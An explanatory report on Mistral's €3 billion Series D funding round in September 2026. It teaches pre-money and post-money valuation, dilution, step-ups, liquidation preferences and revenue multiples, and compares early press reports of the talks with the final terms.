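# Mistral's €3 billion funding round at a €20 billion valuation

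## Mistral and how a company like it raises money

Mistral is a French artificial intelligence company that develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. It sells these models along with the software and computing power that businesses need to use them. In September 2026, when Mistral was three years old, investors paid €3 billion for new shares at a price that valued the company at more than €21 billion. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral, describes the deal as the largest equity fundraising ever completed by a European technology company.

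Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and still run it as chief executive, chief science officer and chief technology officer. They met as students, according to *Building With Mistral* (2023) by Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led Mistral's first funding round, and then went to work for two companies that Mistral now competes with. At Google DeepMind, Mensch was a lead contributor to Chinchilla, a study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. At Meta, Lample and Lacroix developed LLaMA, a language model whose parameters leaked in early 2023 and set off a wave of open-source work.

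Investors in June 2023 were paying mostly for those careers. *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded* (Taylor, 2023) reported that Mistral had no product and about a dozen staff. Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* says the first employee arrived on 5 June and dates the funding round to 13 June. The company released its first model, a small one called 7B, in September.

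### What Mistral sells, and to whom

Much of Mistral's work is free to download. An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose trained parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) other people can copy and run on their own machines. With a closed, or proprietary, model, the customer sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer back, but never gets a copy of the model. Goldman (2025) explains this difference in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* and reports that Mistral, despite giving models away, earned money by charging for its best closed models, for a platform on which technical teams could build with both kinds, and for subscriptions to its chatbot, Le Chat.

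Mistral has since expanded its range of products. In May 2026 it merged Le Chat into Vibe, a single agent that searches a company's files, drafts documents and writes code. Mistral's *Vibe gets to work* (2026) lists prices of $14.99 a month for an individual Pro plan and $24.99 per user for teams, while large companies negotiate their own terms. Studio is a toolkit for building agents and applications. Forge lets a company train a model on its own documents and code, and VentureBeat reported that the training can run on Mistral's machines or inside the customer's own data centre. Since June 2025 Mistral has also offered *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, which the industry often measures in megawatts of electrical power. Mistral also continues to release models, most recently Mistral Large 4 in October 2026.

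The buyers are mostly large organisations with data they don't want to send elsewhere. In its announcement of the September round, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral says it has more than 125 enterprise customers, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Its website also lists NATO, more than 20 national government bodies and Europe's three largest banks. One of the banks, BNP Paribas, uses Mistral's models to speed up identity checks on new clients. These are Mistral's own claims, and they don't show whether a given customer spends fifty thousand euros a year or fifty million.

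Mistral offers these customers what it calls *sovereign AI*, meaning AI whose data, models and computing stay under the control of the country or organisation using it. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep running it even if the supplier raises prices, changes its terms or loses permission to export. This control is the basis of Mistral's pitch to customers and of much of its pitch to investors.

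### The vocabulary of a funding round

Take an invented company, Plume, which makes software that transcribes doctors' dictation. Its two founders own 400,000 shares each. They need €2 million to hire engineers, and they find investors who agree that Plume, as it stands, is worth €8 million. That agreed figure is the *pre-money valuation*. Divide it by the 800,000 existing shares and each share costs €10, so Plume issues 200,000 new shares and the investors pay €2 million for them. The company now has everything it had before plus €2 million in the bank, and its *post-money valuation* is €10 million. Two lines of arithmetic cover all of this:

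- post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money
- new investors' stake = new money ÷ post-money valuation

The new investors hold 20% of Plume, and each founder's stake has fallen from 50% to 40%. This fall in an existing shareholder's percentage when a company issues new shares is called *dilution*. The founders lose no money on paper, since 400,000 shares at €10 are worth €4 million before and after. But they have given up some of their voting power and a share of whatever Plume later earns or sells for.

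A headline that reads "Plume raises €2 million at a €10 million valuation" is ambiguous. If the €10 million includes the new money, the investors own 20%. If it doesn't, the post-money valuation is €12 million and they own 16.7%. The difference matters more when the round is large relative to the company's valuation.

An *equity round* is a sale of newly issued shares to investors. The first is usually a seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. The letters show only the order of the rounds, and none has a standard size. Suppose one fund put in €1.5 million of Plume's €2 million and negotiated the price, which the other investors accepted. That fund is the *lead investor*, which negotiates the terms and usually puts in the most. A valuation is therefore often a price that one investor agreed with the company and the others accepted. Suppose the remaining €500,000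 came from a maker of hospital record systems that wants Plume's software in its own product. That company is a *strategic investor*, one that invests partly for business reasons such as supply or access to technology. It may reasonably pay more than a fund would, because it expects a return that doesn't come through the shares.

A year later, Plume raises a Series A of €5 million at a pre-money valuation of €20 million. It has a million shares before the round, so each costs €20 and the company issues 250,000 more. The post-money valuation is €25 million. Each founder's holding drops again, to 32%, but is worth €8 million. The seed investors' holding drops from 20% to 16%, but they have doubled their money on paper. The €25 million figure is calculated from the €5 million that investors paid for a fifth of Plume, and nobody has offered to buy the whole company at that price.

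Plume could have borrowed instead. *Debt financing* is borrowed money that the company must repay with interest and that gives the lender no shares. On €1 million at 8% for three years, Plume would pay €80,000 a year and then repay the million, and the founders would keep the same share of the company. But the payments fall due whether or not the hospitals buy. The lender gains nothing extra if Plume becomes hugely successful, so it will want steady income or equipment it can seize. Some deals fall between debt and equity, with the investor putting in money that turns into shares later. Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024 was reportedly one of these (Legal IT Insider, *Year-old LLM vendor Mistral AI raises £510m Series B*).

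A company's *annualised run rate* is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Say Plume takes €90,000 in January and €10,000 more each month after that, reaching €200,000 in December. Its run rate is then €2.4 million, though its revenue for the year is only €1.74 million. The *revenue multiple* is the valuation divided by either annual revenue or the run rate, so at €25 million Plume sells for 14.4 times its revenue or 10.4 times its run rate. Both figures are correct, but a growing company will prefer to publish the run rate because it makes the company look larger, and cheaper relative to its sales.

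### Why AI companies raise money so often

Plume might grow mostly on what its customers pay. A company that trains large models can't do that early on, because its costs come before its revenue. It has to reserve chips and data-centre space months ahead and pay researchers through a training run that may disappoint. Once it has a model to sell, customers test it for a while before they sign, then pay by the month or by use. By the time that revenue builds up, rivals have released something better and the company has to pay for its next training run, which is usually bigger.

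Goldman named computing power and hiring top researchers as the two main drains on cash, and noted that competitors quickly match any lead in performance. Contrary Research, which belongs to an investment firm, estimated that in 2024 OpenAI burned about $5.5 billion while bringing in $3.6 billion of revenue, and that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion against revenue of roughly $1 billion. Both companies are far larger now, but the figures give an idea of how far spending can exceed revenue at the stage Mistral has been going through.

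Mistral's founders meant to keep their own gap narrower. Contrary Research describes a strategy of small, efficient open models that customers could host themselves and pay to run. Mistral still has to pay to train each new model, and since it began building data centres it has taken on the heaviest up-front spending in the business. In 2026 it borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a site outside Paris, and TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* reports that it sold capacity there to European industrial groups before the site existed. Banks will lend against capacity that already has buyers, but not against research that may lead nowhere, so equity has to pay for most of that research.

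Raising money in steps can also leave founders with more of the company. If Plume had sold shares for the whole €7 million at its first price of €10, outside investors would own 46.7% of it. Because it raised the money over two rounds and the price doubled in between, they own 36%. Founders who expect the price to rise will want to sell as little as they can early on. Investors often like this too, since they can see whether the product works before they put in more. But the company needs the next round to happen, and if the price has fallen by then, the founders will end up with a smaller share than if they had raised all the money at the first price.

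### Mistral's rounds before 2026

Mistral held four equity rounds in its first two and a half years.

| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105m | €240m (pre- or post-money not stated) | Lightspeed |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385m | €2bn post-money | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Series B | June 2024 | €600m, of which €468m equity | €5.8bn post-money | General Catalyst and DST Global |
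| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7bn | €11.7bn post-money | ASML |

The amounts for each round come from Orrick, which has advised Mistral since its founding. The valuations are harder to interpret. For the seed round, Tech.eu's *FantAstIque! French start-up Mistral AI raises a €105 million Seed round* (2023) reported €240 million without saying whether that included the new money. The investors bought 44% of the weeks-old company if it did, and 30% if it didn't. The lower figure seems likelier, because founders seldom sell nearly half their company at the outset, but this is a guess.

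Mistral's Series A valuation rose between the first reports and the signing. Four months after the seed round, The Information reported that Mistral was looking for $300 million at a valuation of over $1 billion "before the investment" (pre-money). By December the company had raised €385 million in the round. Mistral did not disclose the valuation, and Mukherjee (2023), reporting for Reuters, cited an unnamed source for the figure of €2 billion. The lead investor's lawyers confirmed that figure as post-money in Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents a16z on €385 Million Series A Funding Round* (2023). Subtracting the €385 million gives a pre-money valuation of about €1.6 billion, well above the figure in the early report.

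Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2024) puts Mistral's Series B at €595 million and the post-money valuation at €5.8 billion, while Orrick puts the round at €600 million. Only part of that money bought shares. Sifted's *Mistral closes €600m at €5.8bn valuation with new lead investor* (2024), citing people with direct knowledge of the deal, put the equity at €468 million, and Verdict, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the remaining €132 million was debt. On those figures, the new shareholders received about 8% of Mistral, rather than the 10% that results from dividing the full €600 million by the valuation.

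The Series C is the best documented of the four. The French public investor Caisse des Dépôts published the announcement as *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). It gives a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, so the pre-money valuation was €10 billion. ASML, a strategic investor, led the round and supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion, according to Orrick (2025). That is 11.1% of the post-money valuation, consistent with the stake of around 11% reported in Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025).

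The amounts in the table add up to €2.79 billion raised by the end of 2025, or €2.66 billion without the Series B debt. Published totals differ mainly because some include borrowing. Leprince-Ringuet (2026), in *Mistral in talks to raise at €20bn valuation, reports say*, wrote that the new round would bring the total to €6.5 billion. That figure consists of the €2.79 billion, roughly €0.7 billion of bank loans from early 2026, and the €3 billion still under discussion. About €5.7 billion of it is equity.

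## From the June report to the September deal

Bloomberg first reported on Friday 12 June 2026 that Mistral was in talks to raise a fifth round, of about €3 billion at a valuation of roughly €20 billion. It cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Leprince-Ringuet, summarising the story for Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, wrote that the talks were at an early stage and both figures could still change. The Next Web's *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* adds that, according to the same people, the valuation might rise if demand was strong. Mistral declined to comment.

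Bloomberg did not name any investors either. In *Mistral reportedly seeking $3.5B funding round amid physics AI push* (2026), SiliconANGLE guessed that ASML might take part because existing backers often join late rounds, and ASML did. None of the three outlets said whether the €20 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. Mistral's value before the €3 billion investment would be €20 billion if the figure was pre-money and €17 billion if it was post-money.

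### The talks from April to September

By June, Mistral and Samsung had been in contact for at least two months, though apparently about chip supply rather than the funding round. On 2 April Mensch visited Samsung's chip campus in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, and met Jeon Young-hyun, the head of its semiconductor division. The Korea Times' *Samsung, Mistral AI discuss cooperation in AI memory sector*, citing industry sources, reported that they discussed the supply of AI chips during a memory shortage. Mensch was in South Korea for French president Emmanuel Macron's state visit, and spoke with Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, at the official lunch on 3 April.

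The Korea Times did not mention an investment. In *삼성, ‘유럽의 오픈AI’에 베팅…미스트랄 4.7조 투자판 주도*, published in September, Kwon (2026) traced the two companies' talks on cooperation back to April. Neither article shows when the discussions about memory chips turned to an investment, so it is unclear whether the funding round began with the Hwaseong visit.

After Bloomberg's story, Sifted reported that the Swedish investment firm EQT was in talks to lead or co-lead the round through the Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU-backed fund of about €5 billion that EQT manages. According to Vestbee, Sifted had three sources with direct knowledge of the matter, and neither EQT nor Mistral had confirmed the talks.

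On 21 July Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. A day later the *Financial Times* reported that Samsung was in talks to invest in the round. Reuters repeated the report in *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation* but said it could not immediately verify it. Mistral again declined to comment, and Samsung did not immediately respond. Sifted's *Samsung in talks to back Mistral’s Series D, say reports* (Leprince-Ringuet, 2026) cited one source with direct knowledge who confirmed that Samsung was in talks, but not how much it might invest.

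Accounts of that amount differ. Reuters attributed both "hundreds of millions of euros" and "about €1 billion" to the *Financial Times*. Leprince-Ringuet wrote "up to €1bn". The Next Web's *Samsung reportedly in talks to back Mistral at €20bn valuation* attributed only "hundreds of millions" to the newspaper and said other outlets had rounded up. The Reuters wording makes it more likely that the *Financial Times* gave both figures, with €1 billion as the top of the range.

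On 8 September, Mistral announced a €3 billion Series D at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, an investor since the Series C, as co-leads. The other new investors were the private equity firm Advent, funds and accounts that BlackRock manages, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. Mistral also listed seventeen existing shareholders that invested more money, including ASML, Nvidia, BNP Paribas and Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft was not among them, as Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, confirmed to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

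Samsung and Mistral signed their investment agreement that same day at the Élysée Palace, during a summit between Macron and the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics-Mistral AI Investment Agreement Signed on Occasion of Lee-Macron Summit* (2026). The summit may well have set the date of the announcement.

### Reported terms and final terms

| Term | Reported from June to July | Announced in September |
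|---|---|---|
| Amount | About €3bn | €3bn |
| Valuation | Roughly €20bn, pre- or post-money not stated | More than €21bn post-money |
| Lead investors | None named in June; later the Scaleup Europe Fund as possible lead or co-lead | Samsung as lead, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity as co-leads |
| Samsung's investment | Hundreds of millions of euros, perhaps about €1bn | Not disclosed |
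| Samsung's percentage stake | Not reported | Not disclosed |

The amount stayed at €3 billion, but the change in valuation is harder to judge. TNW (The Next Web) wrote in September that the final valuation was above the summer's €20 billion, which is true only if the €20 billion was post-money. If it was pre-money, Mistral was hoping for a post-money valuation of €23 billion and settled for about €2 billion less.

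Bloomberg's June 2026 valuation was more likely post-money. Shortly before the Series C closed in 2025, Bloomberg reported a valuation of €12 billion, and the final figures were €11.7 billion post-money and €10 billion pre-money. If Bloomberg used "valuation" the same way in June 2026, the price rose by 5% or slightly more over the summer, which fits what its sources had said about demand.

The size of Samsung's investment is the largest gap in the public record. Samsung (2026) announced a "strategic equity stake" without giving a sum or a percentage. MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026) and Kwon both pointed out the omission. ASML's €1.3 billion investment a year earlier was public, but the only figure for Samsung is up to about €1 billion, from July, when negotiations were still going on.

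Samsung led the round, and Mistral named 23 investors. If Samsung invested the most, it paid at least €130 million of the €3 billion, but it could have paid much more. Mistral did not publish what the other investors paid, the exact valuation, or whether any investor received a board seat or special rights.

Reports differ on whether Samsung had invested in Mistral before. Landauro and Howcroft wrote that this was its first investment, while The Decoder's *Samsung deepens its AI empire with a potential billion-euro stake* noted that Samsung's venture arm had invested in 2024. Both can be right if Landauro and Howcroft meant only Samsung Electronics, the company that led the Series D. They also described the round as jointly led by all three firms, whereas Mistral put Samsung first and called the other two co-leads. It isn't public which of the three negotiated the price.

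### How to read a report of funding talks

A story like Bloomberg's is good evidence that talks are happening and of roughly what sum is under discussion that week, but much weaker evidence of how the talks will end, because the reporter's sources don't know that yet.

The terms of Mistral's previous round changed substantially between the first reports and the close. Reuters' *Mistral in talks with VC firms, MGX to raise funds* (2025) summarised a *Financial Times* report of 1 August 2025 that Mistral was in talks with venture capital firms and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, to raise $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. At the exchange rate of the time, that was a little under €0.9 billion at a little under €9 billion. The round closed in September at €1.7 billion and a valuation of €11.7 billion. The amount had roughly doubled, and the valuation had risen by about a third (or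 by about a sixth, if the $10 billion was pre-money). Reuters' summary did not mention ASML, which became the lead investor.

Reports from the last days before that closing were far more accurate. Bloomberg reported a €2 billion investment at a €12 billion valuation, and two sources told Sifted that the valuation would be €11.6 billion post-money, within 1% of the final figure. A figure that precise, and correctly described as post-money, probably came from someone who had seen the deal documents, whereas the "roughly €20 billion" reported in early June could have come from anyone who had heard the pitch.

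The price also rose in the two rounds before that. Clark's *Mistral, an OpenAI Rival in Europe, in Talks to Raise Capital* gave $5 billion in its headline for the Series B, which closed at €5.8 billion, and the Series A closed well above the first reported figure. In all three rounds the price rose whether the early figure was pre-money or post-money. This pattern should not be treated as a rule, because Mistral has raised all its money during a boom in AI investment, and talks that fall apart never produce a final price to compare with the rumour. The Next Web warned in July that early discussions often collapse, get repriced or change investors.

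Early reports are least reliable about who is investing, mainly because their lists of investors are incomplete. Bloomberg named no investors in June 2026, and none of the summer's stories described here mentioned PSG Equity, which ended up as a co-lead. An investor's absence from these reports therefore means little, and being named is somewhat better evidence, but only that the investor is negotiating. The *Financial Times* was right about Samsung in 2026, but MGX did not lead the round that the newspaper had linked it to in 2025.

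A company selling shares might want the story published, because a reported €20 billion valuation gives other investors a starting price and a reason to hurry. The remark that strong demand might push the valuation higher would also help the seller. But a fund that wants credit for being in the deal might talk too, as might an adviser or an investor who was offered a smaller share than it wanted. Bloomberg's description of its sources is too vague to tell which of these they were. Readers can still treat the flattering details with more caution than the unflattering ones, such as the warning that the talks were early. Mistral's refusal to comment isn't evidence either way, since companies in the middle of a negotiation usually refuse whether the story is right or wrong.

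By the evening of 12 June, Sifted, The Next Web and SiliconANGLE had also reported the news, but all three credited Bloomberg and had no source of their own, so all four reports relied on Bloomberg's sourcing. Sifted's reporters later found people who knew about EQT's talks and then someone who knew about Samsung's. Sifted's podcast episode *Inside Mistral’s monster fundraise and Palantir-like repositioning* presents the EQT story as the site's own scoop.

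Articles that repeat another outlet's story can be told apart from those that confirm it by how they cite their sources. "Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar" means the outlet is repeating Bloomberg's story, while "Two sources confirmed to Sifted" means Sifted checked it. Even then, two newsrooms may have spoken to the same person, so the *Financial Times* figure of €20 billion in July supports Bloomberg's less than a fully independent source would.

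Repetition also introduces mistakes. The Next Web's July article says both Samsung and Mistral declined to comment to Reuters, but Reuters had written that Samsung had not responded. The same article gives Mistral's $830 million bank loan as €830 million, which would make it about 15% larger. Neither mistake matters much by itself, but the earliest available source is safer for anyone using these figures in a calculation.

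### Was it the largest round?

Mistral called its Series D the largest equity fundraising round "ever completed by a European technology company". Orrick, Mistral's law firm, only repeated this claim. Mealha (2026), in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round*, attributed it to the company. TNW's article did too, but its headline stated the claim as fact.

Others reported a narrower claim. Landauro and Howcroft limited it to "privately owned" firms, and The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026) to "privately held" ones. Park (2026), in *삼성전자, 미스트랄 4.7조 투자 주도…'AI 동맹' 확대*, reported that the *Financial Times* had also called the round the largest by a private European technology company. The qualification matters because listed companies can also raise very large sums by selling new shares.

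As a rough check, Tech.eu's *Trends* ranks six European deals above Mistral's. Three, by the battery makers Northvolt and Automotive Cells Company and the steelmaker Stegra, were debt and so don't count. The other three are Arm at €4.7 billion, the sports streaming service DAZN at €3.8 billion and the Norwegian software company Visma at €3.0 billion. Tech.eu files all three under "Other", which doesn't show whether the companies issued new shares.

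Arm's deal is easy to set aside because the company raised no money from it. Tech.eu's *Companies* dates the deal to September 2023, the month the chip designer listed on Nasdaq. SoftBank, Arm's owner, sold the shares in that listing and received the proceeds.

DAZN's deal is a stronger challenge to Mistral's claim. In February 2022, its main owner, Access Industries, recapitalised the company, which was and remains private. Most people wouldn't call an owner's support for its own business a funding round, because no outside investor has to agree on a price. But the recapitalisation did put equity into DAZN. If that counts as equity fundraising and DAZN counts as a technology company, Mistral's claim is wrong, even in its narrower form. Visma's figure is the same as Mistral's when rounded to the nearest €0.1 billion, so the list doesn't show which was larger.

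Mistral's deal is, however, the largest on the list that Tech.eu classes as a venture round, meaning a lettered series. The closest recent deal was the banking app Revolut's, at €2.6 billion in November 2025, which was Europe's largest venture deal that year. According to PitchBook's *2025 Annual European Venture Report*, Revolut's deal included a sale of existing shares, so part of the money went to the sellers. Mistral's claim to a record is therefore well supported for venture rounds by European technology companies, but the broader claim it announced is doubtful.

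## How to work out what the valuation means

Anyone who knows the size of a round and its post-money valuation can work out what the company was worth before the money arrived, what percentage the new investors bought, and how much the existing shares gained. Bloomberg's June figures weren't enough for this, because the €20 billion could have been either pre-money or post-money. The €3 billion would buy 15% of Mistral if that figure was post-money and 13% if it was pre-money, a difference of about €400 million in shares.

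The September figures are much clearer. Mistral announced only that the post-money valuation was above €21 billion, but Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026) gives a more exact number. The French news site credits its story to the radio station France Inter, which had spoken to Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, so the €21.3 billion figure probably came from him. Subtracting the new money leaves a pre-money valuation of €18.3 billion. The new shares make up 14.1% of the company, close to the 14.3% they would make up at a valuation of exactly €21 billion.

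| | June, if €20bn was post-money | June, if €20bn was pre-money | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | €17bn | €20bn | €18.3bn |
| New money | €3bn | €3bn | €3bn |
| Post-money valuation | €20bn | €23bn | €21.3bn |
| New investors' stake | 15.0% | 13.0% | 14.1% |
| Pre-money valuation ÷ €11.7bn | 1.45 | 1.71 | 1.56 |

### How much the existing shares gained

The last row of the table shows how much the shares that already existed went up in value. In June The Next Web wrote that the deal would nearly double the price investors had put on Mistral the previous September. The final figures seem to bear this out, since €21.3 billion is 1.82 times €11.7 billion. But €3 billion of the increase is simply the cash that investors paid in. The valuation rose by €9.6 billion, of which only €6.6 billion was a gain on existing shares. Those shares were worth €11.7 billion after the Series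 C and €18.3 billion just before the Series D money came in. Investors call the ratio between the two the *step-up*:

- step-up = new pre-money valuation ÷ previous post-money valuation
- Mistral's Series D: 18.3 ÷ 11.7 = 1.56

So the existing shares gained 56% in a year, not 82%. Comparing two post-money valuations is misleading because it can show a gain even when the existing shares haven't risen in value. For example, if Mistral had raised €3 billion at a pre-money valuation of €11.7 billion, its headline valuation would have risen by 26%, to €14.7 billion, but existing shareholders would have gained nothing.

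Even 56% is probably a little high for the gain per share. It is exact only if Mistral's share count didn't change between the Series C and the Series D, and companies often issue shares between rounds, to employees or to pay for acquisitions. If Mistral had issued 5% more shares in that time, each share would have gained 49%.

ASML (2025) reported in its annual accounts that it held 11.1% of Mistral at the end of December "on a fully diluted basis", which counts every option and convertible as if it had already become a share. ASML's €1.3 billion investment bought the same percentage at the September valuation, so Mistral can't have added many shares in the last months of 2025, though it may have added more in 2026.

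The same formula can be applied to Mistral's earlier rounds.

| Round | Months since previous round | New shares as a percentage of the company | Step-up for existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 6 | 19% | 4.7 or 6.7 times |
| Series B | 6 | 8% | 2.7 times |
| Series C | 15 | 14.5% | 1.7 times |
| Series D | 12 | 14.1% | 1.6 times |

The Series A has two possible step-ups because the seed valuation could be pre-money or post-money, and the Series B figures exclude the debt. The step-ups have shrunk with each round, but the last two cover different lengths of time. As an annual rate, the Series C step-up is about 55%, almost the same as the Series D, so on this measure Mistral's share price has risen at about the same rate since mid-2024.

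Dilution also adds up over several rounds. Someone who held 10% of Mistral after the seed round, and hasn't bought or sold any shares since, would now hold about 5.5%. The founders and anyone else who owned shares before the seed round would together hold between 31% and 38%, minus whatever has gone to employees. This is an estimate from the published rounds, and it doesn't cover voting rights, which don't always match shareholdings.

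### ASML's stake and Samsung's

If ASML had bought nothing in the Series D, its stake would have shrunk from 11.1% to 9.5%, because shares issued before the round now make up only 85.9% of the company. At the Series D price, that smaller stake would still be worth about €2.03 billion, a gain on paper of €730 million over the €1.3 billion ASML paid.

ASML took part in the round, but Mistral did not publish how much it invested. Keeping its full 11.1% stake would have cost ASML €333 million, which is 11.1% of the round. Investing €100 million would have left it with about 10%. If an article still gives ASML's stake as 11%, that figure is either based on the assumption that ASML bought its full share or repeated from 2025. ASML's next annual accounts should show its actual stake.

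ASML's 2025 accounts also give an estimate of Mistral's value between the two rounds. By 31 December, ASML had raised the value of its equity investments by €416 million, to €1.74 billion. The note to the accounts names only one of these investments, Mistral. If the whole amount is Mistral, ASML was valuing the company at about €15.6 billion, less than four months after buying in at €11.7 billion. On that assumption, more than half of ASML's paper gain came by the end of 2025, long before Bloomberg's report.

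That increase was ASML's own estimate and was not based on a new sale of shares. ASML also reports under American accounting rules, using an option that allows a higher value only after an observable transaction. In those accounts, it left its equity investments at cost. On the same day, the stake was therefore valued at €1.3 billion in the American accounts and about €1.7 billion in the others, and both values were correct under the rules that applied.

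Samsung's stake is harder to estimate. The July reports said it was considering investing up to about €1 billion, which would buy 4.7% of Mistral. Journal du Net reports that Samsung made the largest investment in the round, so it paid at least €130 million, the amount each of the 23 named investors would have paid in an equal split. That would buy 0.6%. Samsung's new stake is therefore between 0.6% and 4.7%, unless it paid more than the reports suggested. ASML would have 9.5% even if it bought nothing in this round, and Samsung would have had to supply more than €2 billion of the €3 billion to match that.

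The same arithmetic works for groups of shareholders. According to Journal du Net, European investors supplied half of the money in the round and held two thirds of the company afterwards. This implies that they held about 69% before the round. Their percentage fell because they owned more than half of the old shares but bought only half of the new ones.

### What a headline valuation hides

All of these calculations apply the price of the newest shares to every share in the company, as if all shares were equally valuable. That works for a listed company with one kind of share, but a private company usually creates a new class of shares in each round. The newest class often carries a *liquidation preference*, a right to be repaid before other shareholders if someone buys the company or it closes down.

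After its Series A, Plume, the invented dictation company, has a post-money valuation of €25 million. The Series A investors have paid €5 million for 20%, the seed investors hold 16%, and the two founders hold 64%. Then the business goes badly, and a buyer offers €10 million for the whole company.

| | If all shares are equal | If the Series A is repaid first |
|---|---|---|
| Series A investors | €2m | €5m |
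| Seed investors | €1.6m | €1m |
| Two founders together | €6.4m | €4m |

With the usual form of this right, the Series A investors can either take their €5 million back or give up the right and share the price equally with everyone else. Here they take the €5 million, and the other shareholders divide what is left. A Series A share brings in €20 and a founder's share brings in €5. At a sale price of €5 million or less, the founders would get nothing. In general:

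- payout to the newest investors = the larger of (their percentage × sale price) and (the amount they invested, or the whole sale price if that is smaller)

The right makes a difference only if the company sells for less than €25 million, the headline valuation. Above that, 20% of the price is worth more than €5 million, so the investors take the 20% instead. Part of the €20 they paid for each share was for this protection. The founders' shares don't have it, so multiplying all 1.25 million shares by €20 overstates the company's value.

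*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) presents a model for measuring the difference between a company's headline valuation and its actual value. The model assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their shares and the special rights attached to them, then calculates what the whole company must be worth for that price to be fair. The paper's main example is the payments company Square, which sold shares at $15.46 each in October 2014. Multiplying that price by 388 million shares gave a headline valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised the buyers at least $15.46 a share in a sale and at least $18.56 in a stock market listing, ahead of all other shareholders. Taking these rights into account, the model put Square's value at $2.2 billion.

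Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money from the listing. The 2014 buyers received $93 million of extra shares, as promised. This shows that the protection was worth a lot of money, but it doesn't prove that the model was right, because Square's prospects may have worsened in the meantime.

Generous rights for new investors can make a headline valuation rise while the company loses value. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised its new investors twice their money back. Its headline valuation rose 36% from the previous round, but Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that its value fell 67%.

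In the published version of their study, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) applied the model to 135 American private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. The headline valuation was on average 48% above the calculated value, and for 14 companies it was more than double. In the final draft, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) estimated that ordinary shares, the kind that founders and employees usually hold, were overvalued by 56%. Nearly a third of the companies had ranked their newest investors ahead of all others, and 15% had guaranteed those investors a return if the company went public.

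Dividing Mistral's €21.3 billion by 1.48 would not give a reliable estimate of its true value, because the companies in the study were American and, in the 2017 version, the overstatement ranged from 5% to 250% depending on each company's terms. The study's simplest case is a better guide. In it, a company raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and the new investors get only a right to their money back, ranking equally with earlier investors. Under the model, this company is worth $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. If the company raises $400 million at the same post-money valuation, the overstatement falls to 14%, because protected shares and new cash then make up more of the company.

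Mistral's round, at 14% of the post-money valuation, falls between those two cases of 10% and 40%. If its investors received only standard terms, the same method would put Mistral's value between €16.4 billion and €18.7 billion, probably nearer the lower figure. Stronger terms would reduce it further. This range is a rough illustration, because Mistral's earlier rounds and employee options differ from those in the example. In the model, the overstatement falls from 30% to 23% if shares that the company has set aside for employees but not yet issued are excluded.

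The method also depends on the newest investors having paid a fair price for their shares as an investment. That is less certain when the lead investor, in this case Samsung, is a strategic one. If Samsung accepted a higher price because it also wanted access to Mistral's technology, even the newest shares are worth less than the €21.3 billion figure implies. But the two co-leads, the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, aren't chipmakers like Samsung, and they also accepted the valuation.

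Mistral has not published the terms of its Series D shares, and the note in ASML's accounts gives the size of ASML's stake but not its repayment rights. Readers can check Mistral's articles of association, which must define any special rights attached to its shares. French companies file their articles with the commercial register, though investors can keep other parts of their deal in a private agreement. If the Series D investors have a simple right to be repaid first, they could claim the first €3 billion of any sale below €21.3 billion. The €2.03 billion calculated for ASML's older shares would then be too high, unless those shares have equally strong protection.

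## How to test the price against revenue

At the exchange rate Reuters used on the day of the announcement, Mistral's €21.3 billion valuation is about $24.8 billion. Its public revenue figures range from $200 million for 2025 to a target of $1 billion, so the revenue multiple could be anything from 25 to 124. The figures differ because some are revenue for a whole year, some are run rates, and others are signed contracts or targets. None comes from audited accounts.

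### What Mistral has earned

On 11 February 2026 Mensch told the *Financial Times* that Mistral's annualised run rate was "north of $400 million", up from $20 million a year earlier. According to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*, the figure came from the previous month's sales, so Mistral took in about $33 million in January 2026 and less than $2 million in January 2025. Other outlets, including Sharecast News (2026) and TIME (2026), have since published the $400 million figure, but it probably rests on one executive's statement about one month's sales.

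Forbes' *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026) gives full-year revenue of $200 million for 2025 and reportedly "well short of $50 million" for 2024. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the run rates. If sales had grown by the same percentage every month from January 2025 to January 2026, they would have risen 28% a month, and revenue for 2025 would total only about $110 million. A total of $200 million is possible if sales rose by roughly the same dollar amount each month, which would mean much of the growth came early in the year.

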